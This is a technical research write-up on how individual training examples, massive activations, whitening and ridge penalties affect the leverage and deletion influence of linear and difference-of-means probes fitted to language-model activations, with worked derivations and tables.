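### What changes when the probe adapts

Holding the fit fixed exaggerates both effects, because a real probe adjusts to a long activation during fitting. The table extends the orthogonal example from the section on high dimensions to longer activations, to show how much this adjustment matters. The first leverage column is calculated with the score held at zero, and the other two columns come from a completed fit.

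| Norm | Leverage at a score of 0 | Leverage after fitting | Change in $w$ on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.9996 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 17,536 | 1.0000 | 0.94 | 0.001 |

The longest activation has the highest leverage and the smallest deletion effect. Because the vector is so long, the probe needs only a tiny weight along it to produce a confident score and fit the label. If the activation also has an ordinary part that overlaps with other examples, that part contributes almost nothing to $w$, because the residual is only about $5\times10^{-8}$. The example therefore has almost no effect on how the probe fits the other examples, even if its label is wrong.

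That tiny weight still matters for other activations with the same massive coordinates. Deleting the example changes $w$ by only 0.001, but it changes the score of another activation with the same component, of length 17,536, by about 17. One training example could therefore determine how the probe scores every such token at test time while leaving its scores on ordinary tokens alone, and comparing weight vectors would not reveal this.

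A wrong label has more effect when the long activation lies along directions shared with other examples. Suppose a probe fitted to the other examples gives an activation with label 0 a score of $g=1$, and let $V=x^\top H_{(-i)}^{-1}x=0.1$. Making the activation $c$ times as long multiplies $g$ by $c$ and $V$ by $c^2$. The approximation $z=g+V(y-p)$ then gives the residual $y-p$ after fitting. With a norm ten times as large, deleting the example moves the weights about 12 times as far. Another tenfold increase in norm increases that movement by only 22 percent, because the residual falls to 0.10 in size.

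The effect levels off because the probe needs to change only enough to put the example's score on the side that matches its label. If the label is 1, the first tenfold increase in norm instead shrinks the effect of deleting the example to less than 1/500 of its original size. These numbers are based on the assumption that the curvature from the other examples stays constant.

### Many copies of one vector

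An all-token dataset usually contains more than one first-token activation, and these activations are very similar to one another. Sun and colleagues found that after the early blocks of Llama 2 7B, the tokens with massive activations had cosines close to 1 with one another. A BOS token at position 0 has exactly the same activation in every prompt because it attends only to itself.

Suppose that 1,000 prompts, half with each label, all begin with a BOS token whose activation has a norm of 17,536. These identical activations share the curvature along one direction, so each has a leverage of at most 0.001. If the dataset has 100,000 tokens and the probe has 4,096 coefficients, the average leverage in a weakly penalized fit can be as high as 0.04. The BOS activations could then have below-average leverage despite having the largest norms in the dataset.

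The probe must give all the copies the same score, and because half are labeled positive and half negative, the best score is close to zero. Each copy then has a residual of magnitude about one half. With $\lambda=1$, each contributes a term of length 8,768 to the sum for $w$, but the positive and negative terms cancel. Deleting one positive copy moves the best score to $\log(499/500)=-0.002$, which requires a weight change of only about $10^{-7}$.

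As a group, the copies constrain the probe's weight along their shared direction. They keep it close to zero, at almost exactly the value that offsets the intercept. Removing all of them would free that weight, but they don't directly constrain the other 4,095 dimensions. The constraint on that weight could still matter if the concept depended on one of the massive coordinates.

This example also shows why a dataset's variance can mislead. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that a single token's norm can create a dominant singular value in the matrix of a prompt's activations, so that most of the matrix's squared length lies along one direction. That direction need not carry any information about the prompt. In Owen and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-2-7B, replacing the massive values with their averages over many texts left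 the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, unchanged at 5.13 on Wikipedia articles. Setting them to zero raised it to nearly 9,000. The model therefore depends on the presence of these values but not on their variation between prompts. Dropping the tokens from a probe dataset, by contrast, does not change the language model.

### Probes fitted with and without the first token

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing these derivations. They fitted linear probes to activations from Qwen-1B and from a version trained with an added gate on its attention outputs, in which the largest activation coordinate was only 378. They fitted the probes at every layer, with and without the first position. The probes predicted the next token in Wikipedia text, so they had a class for each token in the vocabulary instead of just two classes.

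After one pass through the raw activations, the probes on the original model did much worse than those on the gated model in layers 8 to 28, and worse than assigning every vocabulary item the same probability. Rescaling each coordinate closed most of the gap without changing which linear predictions were possible, so the activations did contain the necessary information. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17, which disappeared when Kim and colleagues excluded the first position. Training for longer with smaller steps also closed most of the gap, and the probes on the two models then had similar losses with or without the first position.

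The massive activations had mainly made the probes hard to train. An optimizer that uses one step size for all coordinates needs steps small enough for the massive ones, so it learns slowly from the rest. Probes trained for a fixed number of passes, like Reblitz-Richardson's, could have this problem if their data include massive activations. Their weights would then depend on the large norms in a way that leverage and Cook's distance cannot measure. One should therefore check that the gradient is close to zero before diagnosing individual examples.

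Kim and colleagues compared the probes' losses but not their directions. A direct test would be to fit the same concept probe with and without the first position, run both fits to convergence, then measure the angle between the two probes and compare their scores on ordinary tokens. Based on the derivations, the difference should be small in an all-token dataset with balanced labels. A larger difference seems more likely in a mean-pooled dataset where prompt length varies with the label.

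A high cosine between two refits could also come from one shared massive coordinate, so it is worth computing the cosine again without the massive coordinates. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) computes directions for negation in four languages. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, the average cosines between the languages' directions were 0.960 and 0.965, but massive coordinates had substantially inflated them. In Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest coordinate changed the average cosine by at most 0.002. If the test activations include first tokens, their large variance can similarly dominate the covariance-weighted cosine.

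## How do normalization, whitening and regularization change which examples have high leverage?

Researchers often rescale activations before fitting a probe, for instance so that a few huge coordinates don't slow down training. Multiplying every activation by the same invertible matrix changes leverage only if the probe has a ridge penalty. Scaling each activation to length one can change leverage even without a penalty, because it multiplies each example by a different factor. A stronger penalty lowers leverage, but it can give long activations more influence on the probe direction.

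### Linear rescaling acts through the penalty

Standardization subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so the activations have identity covariance. After centring, each operation multiplies every activation by a fixed matrix $A^\top$, so the data matrix $X$ becomes $XA$.

Suppose that $A$ is invertible and the probe has no penalty. The weights $A^{-1}w$ then give the new activations the same scores that $w$ gave the old ones, so the fitted probabilities and the curvature weights $s_i$ stay the same. The new leverage is

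$$\begin{aligned}
h_i&=s_i\,(A^\top x_i)^\top(A^\top X^\top SXA)^{-1}(A^\top x_i)\\
&=s_i\,x_i^\top AA^{-1}(X^\top SX)^{-1}(A^\top)^{-1}A^\top x_i=s_i\,x_i^\top(X^\top SX)^{-1}x_i ,
\end{aligned}$$

which is the old leverage. Cook's distance stays the same too, but angles between weight vectors generally do not.

This invariance requires a converged fit. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) notes that, for least squares with more examples than dimensions, whitening doesn't change the predictions at the optimum but does change them if training stops early. Gradient descent fits high-variance directions first, and whitening removes that order.

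With a ridge penalty, the probe pays for the length of the rescaled weights. In terms of the original weights, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,w^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}w .$$

In terms of the weights $w$ on the original activations, the L2 penalty after standardization is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\sigma_k^2w_k^2$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $k$. After whitening it is $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^\top\Sigma w$, which is $\lambda/2$ times the variance of the probe's scores. Without rescaling, the probe needs a large weight to use a low-variance direction, so the penalty favors high-variance directions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) calls this preference a simplicity bias and shows that whitening removes it.

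In language models, the penalty can favor high-variance directions to an extreme degree. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, accounted for 78 percent of the variance at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. For scores with a given variance, the penalty is therefore about 8,000 times smaller along this component than along a direction with the average variance of the rest.

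In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was 99.9 percent, and dropping the first position of each text lowered it only to 99.7 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same step lowered it from 97 percent to 3 percent. The effect of whitening on a probe can therefore depend heavily on which tokens the dataset includes.

Whitening also changes the effect of a given $\lambda$. A direction with too little variance to add much to the effective degrees of freedom may add almost a full degree after whitening, which raises the average leverage. Multiplying every activation by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by $c^2$. Holstege and colleagues therefore chose the penalty separately for each kind of preprocessing, from 24 values. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) standardizes its activations and notes that most earlier work used raw ones, so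 two papers that report the same $\lambda$ may have regularized their probes very differently.

*Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) points out that the many matrices that whiten the same data differ only by a rotation. Rotations do not change the ridge penalty, so leverage is the same whichever of these matrices one uses. Standardization, by contrast, depends on the coordinate axes.

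### Centring and scaling to unit length

Centring subtracts the mean activation from every example. With an unpenalized intercept, this changes neither $w$ nor the leverages, because the intercept absorbs the shift. If the solver penalizes the intercept, as Tyagi and Heimersheim's does, centring prevents a large shared offset from tilting the probe direction towards the mean activation. Without centring, the probe can raise or lower every score by putting a small weight along the offset, which incurs a smaller penalty than changing the intercept, even if the offset has nothing to do with the concept.

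Scaling to unit length divides each activation by its own norm, so no single matrix can do it. For a probe without an intercept, the Hessian without example $i$ is at least $\lambda I$, which bounds the leverage of a unit-length activation:

$$\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}=s_i\,x_i^\top H_{(-i)}^{-1}x_i\le\frac{s_i}{\lambda}\le\frac{1}{4\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=1$, no leverage can exceed 0.2, whereas the activation of norm 10 in the earlier orthogonal example had a leverage of 0.76. Leverage can still differ between examples, but only because of their directions and fitted probabilities.

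Part of the drop comes from the change of scale. If the original norms were around 100, scaling them to 1 strengthens the penalty about as much as multiplying $\lambda$ by 10,000. Multiplying the unit vectors by a typical original norm afterwards avoids this.

The scaling also discards any information in the norm. If a concept lengthens an activation without changing its direction, positives and negatives become identical. Tokens with massive activations lose most of their other content as well. If the massive coordinate is 17,536 and the rest of the activation has norm 200, the rest shrinks to a norm of about 0.01, and every such token gets nearly the same unit vector.

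The order of centring and scaling to unit length also matters. Centring after scaling makes the norms unequal again. If centring comes first, scaling divides each centred activation by its distance from the mean, which removes the distance that would identify an outlier.

### Full whitening gives every example the same norm

When $d\ge n-1$, the sample covariance is generally singular, and whitening rescales only the directions in which the training activations vary. Let $X_c$ be the matrix of centred activations, with covariance $\Sigma=X_c^\top X_c/n$, and suppose that its rank is $n-1$, the largest that centring allows. Write its singular value decomposition as $X_c=PDQ^\top$, where the $n-1$ columns of $P$ are orthonormal. Then $\Sigma=QD^2Q^\top/n$, so whitening multiplies $X_c$ by $\sqrt n\,QD^{-1}$. The whitened activations are the rows of

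$$Z=\sqrt n\,P,\qquad\text{and}\qquad ZZ^\top=n\,PP^\top=n\Big(I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big).$$

The last equality holds because $PP^\top$ projects onto the column space of $X_c$. Centring makes every column of $X_c$ sum to zero, and the vectors whose entries sum to zero form a space of dimension $n-1$, so the column space must be that entire space.

The diagonal entries of $ZZ^\top$ are $n-1$, so every whitened activation has squared norm $n-1$. The off-diagonal entries are $-1$, so any two whitened activations are $\sqrt{2n}$ apart. Holstege and colleagues derive the same identity but divide by $n-1$ when computing the covariance, so their common squared norm is $(n-1)^2/n$.

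The norm of a whitened activation is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean. This distance identifies atypical examples when there are many more examples than dimensions. When there are more dimensions than examples, it is the same for every example, for the same reason that every unpenalized least-squares leverage equals 1. Exact duplicates are an exception because they lower the rank.

A ridge penalty does not restore the differences. Suppose that the intercept is unpenalized, so the residuals sum to zero. Substituting the inner products above into the weighted sum for $w$ gives example $i$ the score

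$$w\cdot z_i+b=\frac{n}{\lambda}(y_i-p_i)+b .$$

The score depends on the example's label but not on its activation, so all the positives get the same fitted probability and all the negatives share a different one. If the classes are balanced, every example has the same leverage and the same Cook's distance, even if it is atypical or mislabelled.

For 1,200 examples with balanced labels and $\lambda=1$, the probe gives every correct label a probability above 0.99, and each example has a leverage of 0.84. The earlier rough estimate for Ying and colleagues' statements without whitening was 0.08, and $\lambda$ would have to be about 3,500 to bring the average leverage back to that level.

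With balanced classes, all the residuals have the same size, so the whitened probe points along the difference between the class means at every $\lambda$. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves the corresponding population-level result for squared loss, which does not require $d\ge n-1$.

Wadia and colleagues studied whitening without centring, which makes the activations exactly orthogonal when $n\le d$. They prove that a network trained on such data can generalize only by interpolating between training examples. If the whitening is computed from the training and test data together, and there are at least as many dimensions as total examples, the predictions carry no information about the test labels. With centring, the same result follows from the inner products above. A test activation has an inner product of $-1$ with every training activation, and the training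 residuals sum to zero, so the test activation's score is just the intercept.

### Whitening that keeps differences between examples

One remedy is shrinkage, which in its simplest form replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma+\epsilon I$ before whitening. If $\mu_k$ is the variance along principal component $k$, the squared norm becomes

$$\lVert z_i\rVert^2=n\sum_k P_{ik}^2\,\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\epsilon}.$$

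This equals $n$ times the example's leverage in a ridge-penalized least-squares fit to the centred activations, with penalty $n\epsilon$. Components with variance far below $\epsilon$ contribute little, so examples stand out only if they are unusual along the other components. The choice of $\epsilon$ therefore affects which examples look atypical.

Holstege and colleagues adjusted each component's variance separately. Some shrinkage is useful because full whitening can greatly inflate directions whose estimated variance is tiny. In their simulations with 1,000 examples, this made full whitening do badly when the number of noise coordinates was close to the number of examples.

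Another option is to whiten only the $K$ largest principal components. The squared norms then average $K$ and can range from 0 to $n-1$. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) used 200 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 components to correct its probe directions for covariance when measuring accuracy. The paper's stated reason is that the dimension exceeds the number of training examples. But it describes a split with 8,000 training prompts per concept, so full whitening would not have made all the norms equal.

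An example can look ordinary after this step if its unusual part lies outside the $K$ components. An extreme example can also create its own component. If it is the only example with a nonzero value along some direction, its whitened value there is $\sqrt{n-1}$ regardless of the original value's size, so whitening limits the outlier's length but leaves it isolated.

Whitening amplifies noise when too many components are kept. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes a constructed representation made of three underlying variables and a little noise. The variables predict more than 95 percent of the variance in three whitened components but less than 30 percent in 64, because whitening gives the noise components the same variance as the others.

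A third option is to estimate the covariance from separate data, such as many unlabelled activations from the same layer. With far more reference activations than dimensions, the proof of equal norms no longer applies. If the reference data resemble the probe's training data, the squared norms average about $d$, and an atypical example can again stand out. The two datasets need to use the same token positions. A reference set with many first tokens would have enormous variance in the massive coordinates, so whitening with it would shrink those coordinates almost to zero in a last-token dataset.

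### A strong penalty gives long activations more influence

Increasing $\lambda$ lowers every leverage in the orthogonal example from the section on high dimensions, where one activation has norm 1 and the other norm 10. The last column of the table below compares their contributions to $w$, which are also their deletion effects.

| $\lambda$ | Leverage, norm 1 | Leverage, norm 10 | Contribution of norm 10 relative to norm 1 |
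|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.19 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.024 | 9.8 |

At $\lambda=1$, the longer activation's small residual offsets its extra length. At $\lambda=1{,}000$, the penalty keeps the scores so close to zero that both residuals are about one half. Each example then contributes roughly $\lVert x_i\rVert/(2\lambda)$, so the longer one contributes almost ten times as much.

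Stronger regularization can reduce an example's leverage while increasing its effect on the probe's direction. Consider 64 activations at right angles to one another, one with norm 10 and the rest with norm 1. As $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 1,000, the leverage of the longest activation falls from 0.76 to 0.024, but the angle by which deleting it turns the probe grows from 6 to 51 degrees.

Low leverage under a strong penalty therefore means only that the penalty supplies most of the curvature. Deleting one example can still change the fit far more than deleting another. In Zou and colleagues' theory, leverage is of order $1/(1+\lambda)$, so the influence function estimates these deletion effects accurately under a strong penalty, as it did in Rubinstein and Hopkins' refits. Cook's distance does reflect the difference between examples here. At $\lambda=1{,}000$ it is about 98 times as large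 for the longer activation, roughly the square of the ratio between the two deletion effects.

A stronger penalty and scaling to unit length both lower leverage, but they have opposite effects on the influence of long activations. After scaling to unit length, the two activations in the table would contribute equally at any $\lambda$.

### Deleting an example also changes the scaling

Holstege and colleagues estimate their preprocessing from the training activations and apply it unchanged to the test data, as is standard practice. A training example therefore affects the probe both through its term in the loss and through the means, standard deviations or covariance used to rescale every other example. The formulas for leverage and one-step deletion account only for the effect through the loss, because they treat the rescaled activations as fixed. Measuring the full effect of deleting an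 example requires repeating the preprocessing without it before refitting the probe.

Whitening can greatly change the angle between near-duplicates. Suppose the activations are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, which are only 5.7 degrees apart, and both have label 1. Whitening them without centring puts them at right angles. A ridge-penalized logistic probe trained on the whitened activations without an intercept gives them equal scores, so its direction in the original coordinates is $(1,0)$.

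Suppose we now delete the first activation. If we keep the whitening fixed, the refitted probe points along $(0,1)$ in the original coordinates, a turn of 90 degrees. It gives the deleted activation a score of zero, as if the near-duplicate gave no information about its label. If we repeat the whitening after the deletion, the probe points along $(1,0.1)$, a turn of 5.7 degrees. The one-step estimate is exact for orthogonal activations, so it gives the same 90-degree turn as fixed whitening, which is wrong for the full procedure of whitening and refitting.

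The same problem affects any set of linearly independent activations with $n\le d$. If the whitening is fixed and does not centre the activations, the refitted probe gives every deleted example a score of zero, so we cannot use that score to tell whether the remaining examples support the deleted example's label.

Standardization can also hide an example's influence when that example largely determines a coordinate's scale. Suppose that 1,199 of 1,200 activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one coordinate, and the last has a value of 17,536 there. The coordinate's overall standard deviation is then about 506, so dividing by it shrinks the standard deviation of the other 1,199 to about 0.002. At $\lambda=1$, the probe can hardly use this variation, even if it carries the concept. Deleting the extreme example makes the coordinate usable only if the remaining activations are standardized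 again before refitting.

Comparing the two fits requires converting both weight vectors to the original coordinates, because each fit has its own scaling. After standardization, this means dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this before removing a probe direction from a network's activations, and warns that using the standardized weights directly would remove a different direction.

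Estimating the scaling from separate data closes this second route. Deletions then leave the scaling unchanged, and the one-step estimate targets the correct refit.

### How far preprocessing moves the probe

Published comparisons measure accuracy or direction, not the leverage of individual examples, but a simulation by Holstege and colleagues suggests which examples might be affected. Each of their 1,000 examples has a core feature that follows the label, a spurious feature on a larger scale that agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, and many noise coordinates. A probe fitted to the raw data relies on the spurious feature and, when there are enough noise coordinates, uses them to fit the 10 percent of examples that this feature would misclassify. Few other examples support the fit along those noise directions, so deleting one of these exceptions would probably have a large effect.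 Whitening makes the probe rely mainly on the core feature, so it should depend less on noise to fit the exceptions.

They also fitted probes to features from image and text networks that they had fine-tuned. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points over raw features and by 23.6 points over standardized ones. When converted to the original coordinates, the whitened probe relied on directions with much lower variance than those the raw probe used. The same shift occurred on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Preprocessing can therefore change a probe's direction without clearly changing its accuracy.

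On the activations of a generative language model, Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared the difference between class means, $\mu_+-\mu_-$, with a version corrected for covariance, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ here is the covariance within the classes. The corrected version is the difference between the class means after whitening with $\Sigma$, converted to the original coordinates. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.02, the lowest of those reported earlier. Estimation noise may explain some of the difference between them. With 5,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and almost no shrinkage, the covariance would be close to the nearly singular case in which whitening did badly in Holstege and colleagues' simulations.

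## Are difference-of-means probes easier to diagnose?

A difference-of-means probe points along $\delta=\mu_+-\mu_-$, so an example affects it only through the mean of its own class. The effect of deleting an example therefore has a short exact formula. That effect can still be large, because a single activation can shift a mean by any amount.

Researchers often fit many such probes at once. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) fitted 480 to find out whether Llama-3.3-70B distinguishes test prompts from real ones. They fitted one for each combination of layer and dataset, across 80 layers and six datasets, and the best probe from each dataset had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.83.

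### The exact deletion effect

Suppose that $x$ is one of $m$ positive examples with mean $\mu$. Without it, the mean is $(m\mu-x)/(m-1)$, so

$$\mu_{(-i)}-\mu=-\frac{x-\mu}{m-1}.$$

The vector $\delta$ changes by the same amount, or by the opposite amount if $x$ is a negative example. The formula is exact and uses no Hessian or fitted probability. It is the least-squares deletion formula for an intercept-only model, in which every example has leverage $1/m$. An outlying activation has the same leverage as any other, but its deviation $x-\mu$ is larger.

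Deleting $k$ examples of one class changes that class's mean by $-\sum(x_i-\mu)/(m-k)$, which is also exact. If the data are contrast pairs, deleting pair $i$ changes $\delta$ by $-(\Delta_i-\delta)/(m-1)$, where $\Delta_i$ is the pair's positive activation minus its negative one.

To find the turn, let $D$ be the length of $\delta$ and split $x-\mu$ into a part $r_\parallel$ along $\delta$ and a part of length $r_\perp$ at right angles to it. Deleting a positive example turns the direction by

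$$\arctan\frac{r_\perp}{(m-1)D-r_\parallel}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. For a negative example, the sign of $r_\parallel$ is reversed.

With $m=100$ and class means 10 apart, deleting an activation that lies 30 beyond its class mean along $\delta$ shortens the difference vector to 9.7 without turning it. Deleting one that lies 30 from the mean at right angles to $\delta$ turns the vector by 1.7 degrees. The turn is about 72 degrees at a distance of 3,000, and 87 degrees at 17,536, the size of the massive activation in Qwen-1B. In the orthogonal example from the section on large norms, deleting an activation of that length changed the logistic weights by only 0.001.

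A wrong label alone has much less effect. If an example at the exact centre of the negative class is mislabelled as positive, deleting it lengthens $\delta$ by one percent without changing the direction of $\delta$.

An outlier that largely determines the probe's direction can look like a good example in the training scores. Suppose that the mean of 99 positives is 10 away from the negatives' mean, and the last positive is 3,000 away from the mean of the other 99, at right angles to the line between the two means. This outlier shifts the positive class mean by 30, so the fitted direction is only 18 degrees from the direction that runs from the other positives to the outlier. The outlier then has by far the highest score of any positive, and anyone who looked at the top-scoring examples would take it for the clearest case of the concept.

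The turn also depends on $D$, which can be short even when the individual differences are long. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the differences within contrast pairs have similar lengths across datasets, but their averages vary widely in length because the differences partly cancel. With class means 3 apart instead of 10, deleting the activation that lies 30 from its class mean turns the direction by 5.8 degrees.

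### How logistic regression differs

The one-step estimate for a logistic probe is $(p_i-y_i)H^{-1}x_i/(1-h_i)$, and each of its factors behaves differently from its counterpart in the formula for means.

A logistic probe's residual never exceeds one in absolute value, but the deviation $x-\mu$ is unbounded. An activation far out on the correct side of the decision boundary therefore still shifts its class mean, even though a logistic probe may barely depend on it.

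The inverse Hessian reduces changes along directions in which the other examples supply a lot of curvature. Changes to a mean are not reduced in any direction, so an activation that deviates along a high-variance direction turns $\delta$ by the full amount.

The factor $1/(1-h_i)$ is larger for isolated examples. For the mean of a class with $m$ examples, it is $m/(m-1)$ for every example, so similar examples do not make up for a deleted one.

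Duplicates can still mask each other when influence is measured by the angle. Suppose that two of the hundred positives lie 3,000 away at the same point, again at right angles to the line between the other means. Together they turn the direction by 81 degrees, but deleting one turns it back by only 9 degrees because the other keeps it near the same place. Ranking examples by how far each deletion turns the direction would understate the influence of both. The length of the change in the vector, about 30 here, does not have this problem, so it is worth ranking the examples by both measures.

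### Long difference vectors in language models

In one reported case, a few examples dominated a mean direction in a language model. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) compares the plain average of difference vectors with an average taken after scaling each vector to length one. On Gemma 3 27B, scaling improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts, and no concept lost more than one point. The largest gain, 6.54 points, was for a Golden Gate Bridge concept, where a few samples had difference vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. If 5 vectors in 100 are ten times as long as the others, they make up 34 percent of the summed length.

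Across the 20 concepts, the gain correlated at 0.65 with the coefficient of variation of the vectors' lengths (their standard deviation divided by their mean). This relation did not hold for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, whose difference vectors vary less in length, so the paper recommends unit-length averaging only for Gemma 3 27B. The paper tested reweighting all the samples rather than deleting the long ones, but the coefficient of variation takes almost no compute to calculate and gives a reasonable first warning.

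*SafeSteer* (2025) does the opposite. It discards the half of the difference vectors with the smallest norms, reasoning that a small difference may mean the model did not separate harmfulness from topic. That reasoning may be right for typical pairs, but the filter also keeps every extreme vector and doubles its weight in the average.

### A strong ridge penalty leads to the difference of means

As the penalty on a logistic probe grows, its direction tends to that of a difference-of-means probe. The proof needs only the earlier identity for $w$ as the residual-weighted sum of the activations, divided by $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increases, $w$ shrinks to zero and every score approaches the intercept, so all the fitted probabilities approach the same number. With an unpenalized intercept the residuals sum to zero, which forces that number to be $n_+/n$, the fraction of positives. Each positive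 then has a residual of $n_-/n$ and each negative one of $-n_+/n$. Substituting these gives

$$w\approx\frac{n_+n_-}{\lambda n}\,(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

This holds for any class balance. If the solver penalizes the intercept, the probabilities approach one half instead, and the limit is proportional to $n_+\mu_+-n_-\mu_-$. When the classes differ in size, that vector includes part of any offset shared by all activations. Class weights that give both classes the same total weight, like Tyagi and Heimersheim's, restore the difference of means.

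The limit explains why a strong penalty gave long activations more influence in the previous section. Deleting an activation affects a probe close to this limit as it would affect a mean, so nothing reduces the influence of long activations.

How strong the penalty must be follows from a single Newton step. Starting from zero weights and the best constant intercept, the step ends at

$$w=\Big(\Sigma_T+\frac{\lambda n}{n_+n_-}I\Big)^{-1}\delta ,$$

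where $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance of all the activations together. The difference of means emerges when $\lambda$ is far above $n_+n_-/n$ times the largest variance. For 1,200 statements with balanced labels, that factor is 300. At $\lambda=1$, the activations would need variances far below 1/300 in every direction.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues evidently did not work near this limit. The absolute cosine between their logistic and difference-of-means directions averaged 0.069, whereas in the limit it would be 1 for probes fitted to the same activations.

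A similar result holds for the support vector machine, which replaces the logistic loss with one that is zero for every example beyond the margin. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, prove that with balanced classes and a strong enough penalty, its direction is exactly the difference of means. With unbalanced classes, the two directions are only close. They also found that the intercept can then assign every example to the larger class even though the direction is still good. A logistic probe has the same problem, since its intercept tends to $\log(n_+/n_-)$ as the penalty grows. The intercept does not affect AUROC, so poor accuracy at a threshold of one half does not show that a strongly penalized direction is bad.

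For some data, the limit is also the most accurate choice. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier finding that an infinite ridge penalty gives the lowest test error for two balanced Gaussian classes, with either squared or hinge loss. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) uses error bounds to reach a similar conclusion for data in which, roughly, no direction has far more variance than the rest. Language-model activations do not meet this condition, and correcting for their covariance can raise accuracy considerably.

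### The covariance-corrected version

The corrected direction is $\theta=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. This is the direction of linear discriminant analysis, which dates back to Fisher in 1936. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (2019) reports that, for its Gaussian model, unpenalized logistic regression and discriminant analysis reach the same optimal direction when examples far outnumber dimensions.

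Deleting an example now changes $\theta$ in two ways, through the class mean and through $\Sigma$. Both changes are simple enough for an exact formula. Write $r=x-\mu$ for a positive example and estimate $\Sigma$ with the divisor $n$ before and after the deletion, which affects only the length of $\theta$. The Sherman–Morrison identity then gives

$$\theta_{(-i)}-\theta=\frac{(m/n)\,t-1}{(m-1)(1-\kappa)}\,\Sigma^{-1}r,$$

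$$t=r^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta,\qquad \kappa=\frac{m}{(m-1)n}\,r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r .$$

The $-1$ comes from the mean, and the term with $t$ comes from the covariance. Here $t$ is the example's score relative to the average score of its class, and $\kappa$ acts as the leverage. With balanced classes, the two effects cancel at $t=2$, so deleting such an example changes nothing, however far it lies from its class mean.

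The next table compares the two mean-based probes on a small calculated example. The example has 99 ordinary positives and 100 negatives, with means 10 apart and a within-class variance of 1. One extra positive lies at the listed distance from the mean of the ordinary positives, and its angle is measured from the line between the two ordinary means. The last two columns show how far deleting the extra positive turns each probe's direction.

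| Distance | Angle | Difference of means | Covariance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90° | 1.7° | 0.3° |
| 3,000 | 90° | 72° | 0.004° |
| 30 | 45° | 1.2° | 34° |
| 3,000 | 45° | 34° | 45° |

When the outlier is at right angles to the concept direction, it inflates the variance along its own direction, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ then reduces the probe's weight there almost to zero. At 45 degrees it does harm because it creates a correlation between the concept and an unrelated direction, which the covariance correction removes from the probe as if it were a property of the whole dataset. In a logistic fit, the residual of this second outlier would be close to zero because it lies far on the correct side. Correcting for covariance therefore protects the probe against some outliers and makes it much more sensitive to others, and distance alone does not distinguish them.

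Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1970s. Campbell (1978), in *The Influence Function as an Aid in Outlier Detection in Discriminant Analysis*, showed that an example's influence on the squared Mahalanobis distance between two classes is a quadratic function of its score relative to its class's average. Pires and Branco (2002), in *Partial Influence Functions*, treated the classes as separate samples and derived influence functions for the discriminant coefficients. Riani and Atkinson (2001) mention a 1991 study by Critchley and Vitiello of how deleting one case changes the estimated probability of misclassification.

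Prendergast and Smith (2019), in *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis*, extended the theory to any number of classes and measured influence by the correlation between old and new scores, which suits probes well. For two classes, their influence is a product of two factors. One is the example's squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean, leaving out the part along the discriminant. The other depends only on the example's scores, and it vanishes at the same value of $t$ as the exact formula above. (They also write that an example has no influence if its deviation from the overall mean is orthogonal to the discriminant, but their formula gives a positive value there.)

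They tested the theory on 13 chemical measurements of Italian wines from three grape varieties. The influence functions closely matched the effects of actually deleting wines, but this may not hold for probe datasets, which have far more dimensions. As in the table, distance was a poor guide to influence. The largest outlier by Mahalanobis distance was also the most influential wine, but the second largest had little influence, and the second most influential wine ranked only 15th by distance.

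*Diagnostics in Linear Discriminant Analysis* shows that regression's influence measures are inappropriate for finding the influential cases in discriminant analysis, even though fitting 0/1 labels by least squares gives a weight vector parallel to $\theta$. The least-squares deletion formula still gives the correct direction after an example is removed, because the two methods give the same direction on any dataset with an invertible covariance, including the one without that example. One can therefore use the formula to compute the new weight vector and measure how far its direction has turned.

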